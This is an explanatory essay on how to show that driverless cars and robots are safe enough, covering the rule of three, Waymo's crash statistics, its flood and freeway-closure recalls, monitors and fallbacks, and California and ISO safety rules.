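Suppose a car fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure probability that is still plausible:

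$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the failure probability were higher than $3/n$, $n$ trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. A car that has stopped behind the lorry 1,000 times without a collision may still collide in up to 3 of every 1,000 stops, or about once a week if it makes 50 such stops a day.

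A system that has run for some period without a failure could still average up to three failures in each later period of the same length. A warehouse robot that has gone a year without injuring anyone could still injure an average of three people a year. To show that it injures at most one person in ten years, its owner needs 30 robot-years without an injury. Thirty robots can accumulate that record in one year if they run the same software in similar buildings.

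Road deaths are rare per mile driven. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 road deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has a lower death rate, a company would have to drive it for about 272 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe as the average would still average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would fail the test 78% of the time.

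By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance required. But its record includes at least one death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Counting one death, regardless of fault, changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and raises the required distance to about 430 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

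Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because the sample contains only crashes that people had.

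### Why old miles may not count

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same failure probability and that failures are independent, but neither assumption holds on real roads.

Software updates are the most obvious problem. If a new release has driven 10 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, 27 times the national rate. Miles driven by earlier releases still count as evidence if the update was small, but nobody can say exactly how much. Waymo pools all its releases in its published statistics because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. Waymo relies on a separate review to decide whether a new release is safe.

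New cities and weather cause a similar problem. If 1% of those 10 million miles were in heavy rain, the car has driven only 100,000 miles in such conditions, and having no crashes over that distance is compatible with an underlying rate of one every 33,000 miles. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

Failures also cluster. A thousand cars that each pass the same junction a thousand times haven't completed a million different trials. If a road crew then closes a lane in a way the software handles badly, several cars may make the same mistake within hours. The fleet's record therefore looks better than it should until such a change occurs, when it suddenly gets much worse.

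### What a system can add to its policy

Testing alone is unlikely to show that a policy is safe enough, and developers don't usually rely on the policy alone. They can add restrictions and backups, but each can fail in its own ways.

An *operational design domain* specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which a machine may work. Restricting the machine to this domain is the simplest protection, since a car kept in the depot during a blizzard doesn't need to be able to drive on snow. The protection fails if conditions change during a drive or if the car cannot detect that it has left the domain, and a flash flood can cause both problems.

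A *monitor* checks whether the current input resembles the training data, for example by measuring how much the outputs of several networks differ. The threshold for raising an alarm is hard to set. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and the monitor catches nearly all of these but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. A car that stopped each time would be useless as a taxi and a hazard to the traffic behind it. If the developers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, the monitor misses more of the dangerous scenes.

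A *rule-based safety layer* overrides the policy when it breaks a fixed rule. For the braking car, the rule could be to brake fully once the distance to the lorry falls to

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \mu g} + v t$$

where $t$ is the braking delay. With an assumed friction of 0.3, a delay of 0.3 s and a speed of 15 m/s, this distance is 42.7 m. The policy may brake earlier but not later, so it no longer matters whether training taught it to brake late. However, the rule is only as good as its assumptions and its inputs. On ice with friction 0.1, the car would still hit the lorry at about 12 m/s, and the rule does nothing at all if the sensors miss the lorry.

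As a last resort, the machine can make a *safe stop*. This works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a car that stops in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing makes the situation more dangerous. A humanoid that cuts its motors falls over and may hit someone.

*Remote help* lets a car request information from a person about a confusing scene. At Waymo, the car continues to drive itself while the person responds. This is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and staff can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars sends one request an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 people can handle them. If a city-wide event makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights and robotaxis stopped in the road, causing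 gridlock. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that the outage created a backlog of requests.

A fallback tends to fail in the same conditions as the policy it backs up. If a policy fails on one drive in 1,000 and its fallback independently misses one failure in 100, both fail on one drive in 100,000. If a tenth of the policy's failures happen in heavy rain that also disables the fallback, both fail on about one drive in 9,000, roughly eleven times as often.

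### How Waymo prepares for new conditions

Waymo's work on snow shows how a company can prepare for conditions its service has rarely encountered. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. On closed courses, engineers make the cars lose traction on ice. The company also simulates rare events, such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

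Waymo's software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip. The cars also share their measurements with the rest of the local fleet. This would be very valuable to a car that has to choose when to brake, because it could use wheel slip measured by a car ahead of it. Waymo also restricts when its cars operate according to local conditions, so it doesn't rely on driving skill alone.

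Even 50,000 snowy miles without an injury would not rule out a rate of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities. The case for driving in snow therefore has to rest mainly on closed-course tests, simulation and operating restrictions.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generative world model, a neural network based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces artificial camera and lidar data. Engineers can use it to create scenes that the cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado. This removes much of the work of building scenes by hand. But a realistic-looking scene is of little use if the simulator gets the physics wrong, for example by letting the car drive through deep water undamaged.

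In 2022, Waymo researchers published a method that combined imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning and failed less often in difficult simulated scenarios than imitation alone. The company has also said that it uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train its driving software, but it has not published how much of its cars' behaviour comes from that training, as opposed to imitation, hand-written rules or maps. The incidents below are therefore evidence about a complete driving system in unusual conditions, and nothing public shows that reinforcement learning caused them.

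### Standing water

On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April, another drove onto a flooded road there and was swept into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. A recall of a robotaxi fleet mostly means changing the software.

IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* explains that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, yet still let it continue into the water on roads with higher speed limits. A monitor that was better at detecting unfamiliar scenes might not have helped, since the car had already detected that something was wrong but did not respond correctly.

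As an interim fix, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain. On the day of the second incident, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. This order makes sense because a company can restrict service in hours but may need months to change and test the driving software. But the restrictions apparently weren't enough. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets.

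### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended freeway service and in June recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

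Reasonable safety requirements can conflict. A car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid a lorry obeys one requirement and breaks another, so adding requirements does not automatically make a system safer. Developers also have to decide which requirement takes priority in situations they may not have imagined.

After a software update, Waymo's cars returned to freeways from 29 July. Less than four months later, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass police cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a *traffic break*, in which officers weave across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. It stayed back only after several officers had blocked its path. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering a traffic break for the first time as a newcomer to California, and slowing down and staying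 behind the police despite being confused. A person who doesn't know the manoeuvre can still guess what police with flashing lights want drivers to do.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the restriction will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem, including how its cars respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

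Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they covered all 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy on 20 November. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand at junctions. It followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle had obeyed an officer's signal and the officer was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

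Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

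Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents, and some repeat failures are to be expected when a fleet drives millions of miles a week. The recurrences are still worrying because they suggest that an update can correct the examples engineers know about without correcting the general weakness, much as a policy can pass a test on old levels and fail on new ones. Construction zones are also foreseeable, though road crews set them up in many different ways.

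### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's crash record on city streets is nevertheless very good. Its latest comparison covers the 271.3 million miles driven in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
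| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo compares its own crashes, taken from mandatory reports to NHTSA, with human crashes in police records from the same counties. It gives more weight to areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human count, assuming that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. This correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

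The reduction in injury crashes was 96% for crashes between vehicles at junctions and 93% for those involving pedestrians, but only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so the software may be unable to prevent some of these.

A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million miles, also found large reductions in crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The rate of these reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Because results vary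 this much between cities, the overall figure may not apply to the next one.

An insurance study of 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found injury claims 90% lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in recent models. This makes one objection to Waymo's safety record look weak. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects more convincingly that aggregate figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents.

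The closed freeway lanes are an example. The comparison excludes freeways, and driving into a closure counts as a crash only if the car hits something. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeatedly make a mistake that a regulator calls an imminent hazard.

Residents also experience the total number of crashes, not the rate per mile. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, even though the company's crash rate per mile is falling.

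### What the rules and standards require

California has some of the most detailed rules for driverless cars in the United States, and it revised them in April 2026. Before a company can deploy a vehicle, its testing must satisfy the DMV that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Inside Global Tech points out that the regulations don't define this term. The DMV can therefore respond to new evidence, but a company can't calculate in advance how many miles or tests would be enough.

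The revised rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* cover more than the driving software. They include stricter criteria for safety readiness, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting. Emergency officials can declare a temporary no-go zone, which driverless cars must leave or avoid. In effect, this lets officials shrink the operational design domain when the car can't recognise the emergency itself. The DMV can also restrict one part of a service, as it did with freeways, without banning the whole service.

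US federal oversight relies largely on crash reports, investigations and recalls after the event. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a tougher comparison than Waymo's, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive.

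Technical standards mostly require a reasoned argument for safety. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a camera that misreads a wet road. The American standard UL 4600 describes how to build a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step.

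For the braking car, the main claim might be that it does not hit stopped vehicles within its operational design domain. This depends on the smaller claims that the sensors detect a lorry at least 60 m away, that the brakes respond within 0.3 s, that the car never starts braking later than 42.7 m from the lorry, and that it never drives where friction is below 0.3. Testing each of these is far easier than waiting for collisions. The weak point of a safety case is that it has no evidence about hazards nobody listed. Waymo uses a safety case to approve its software and treats the crash comparison as a later check on that process.

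Factory robots must meet stricter numerical limits. Under the widely used standard ISO 13849-1, engineers assign a required performance level to each safety function, such as stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. At level d, which is common for industrial robots, the function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known reliability of simple, duplicated components.

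Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so developers usually keep the policy out of the safety function. The policy can move the arm freely within limits on speed, force and position that separate certified hardware enforces. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), also requires a risk assessment of the whole installation. This includes the tool and the workpiece, since even a gentle arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

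This approach is harder to apply to humanoids, since a robot that has to keep balancing has no safe state without power. ISO has been working on a separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. In Europe, a new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machine-learning components with "self-evolving" behaviour if they perform a safety function. A policy that keeps updating its weights could fall under this rule if it controlled such a function.

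### What has to come before deployment

Kirk and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning will need robust algorithms for uses like these. People who agree can still mean different things when they require robustness before deployment.

The strictest interpretation is that the policy itself must be robust before anyone deploys it. The best argument for this is that when a hazard appears suddenly, such as a child running into the road, a remote helper can't respond in time and a monitor can only trigger the brakes. The flooded road case also supports this interpretation, since the car detected the hazard and still drove on. In addition, backups share sensors, maps and power with the policy, so they may fail when a fragile policy does.

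But the requirement is impossible to meet literally, because no policy works in every environment and no feasible test could show that one did. It would also forbid harmless uses. A clumsy policy can sort parcels inside a locked cage, and a poor algorithm-control policy can run alongside the default settings with little downside.

A more practical requirement is that the whole system be robust within stated limits. This is close to what safety standards already require, and engineers can test it. It also allows a policy with limited abilities to be useful, provided that something reliable keeps it out of conditions it can't handle, such as ice. However, conditions can move outside the limits during a drive with no signal to the software, for example when water rises or police stop traffic. Even a limit that seems clear, such as "freeways in dry weather", doesn't settle whether a freeway with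 a closed lane is included. If a company responds to each failure by adding an exception to its operational design domain, the system may still count as robust even though the car can't recognise many of the exceptions.

Others argue that companies can begin with narrow deployment and use the data it produces to make their systems more robust. Rare hazards seldom occur in test drives, so a company that waits for a complete list of them may never deploy. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If such cars did a tenth of American driving and caused 10% fewer deaths per mile, they would save about 370 lives a year at the 2025 rate.

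That argument assumes the cars are already safer, but a company cannot show this for deaths when it starts. Injury crashes are common enough that a few million miles can show whether the cars have fewer of them. The disagreement is then about whether fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. In ordinary city traffic they probably do, since serious injuries in Waymo's data fell even more than minor ones. There is much less reason to expect this for failures peculiar to the software, such as driving at speed among road workers.

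Another objection is that passengers choose to ride in the car, but road workers and pedestrians have not consented to take part in its development. Collecting data also does not guarantee learning from it, as the cases of construction zones and school buses show.

Waymo's practice combines the last two positions. It tests with a specialist behind the wheel, reviews safety, then tests without the specialist, then with employees as passengers, and only later admits the public. Starting narrowly protects people only if the company or a regulator is willing to narrow the service again when it fails. California narrowed the service on freeways within days of the I-280 incident, but only after a recall and an update had failed to keep the cars out of closed lanes.
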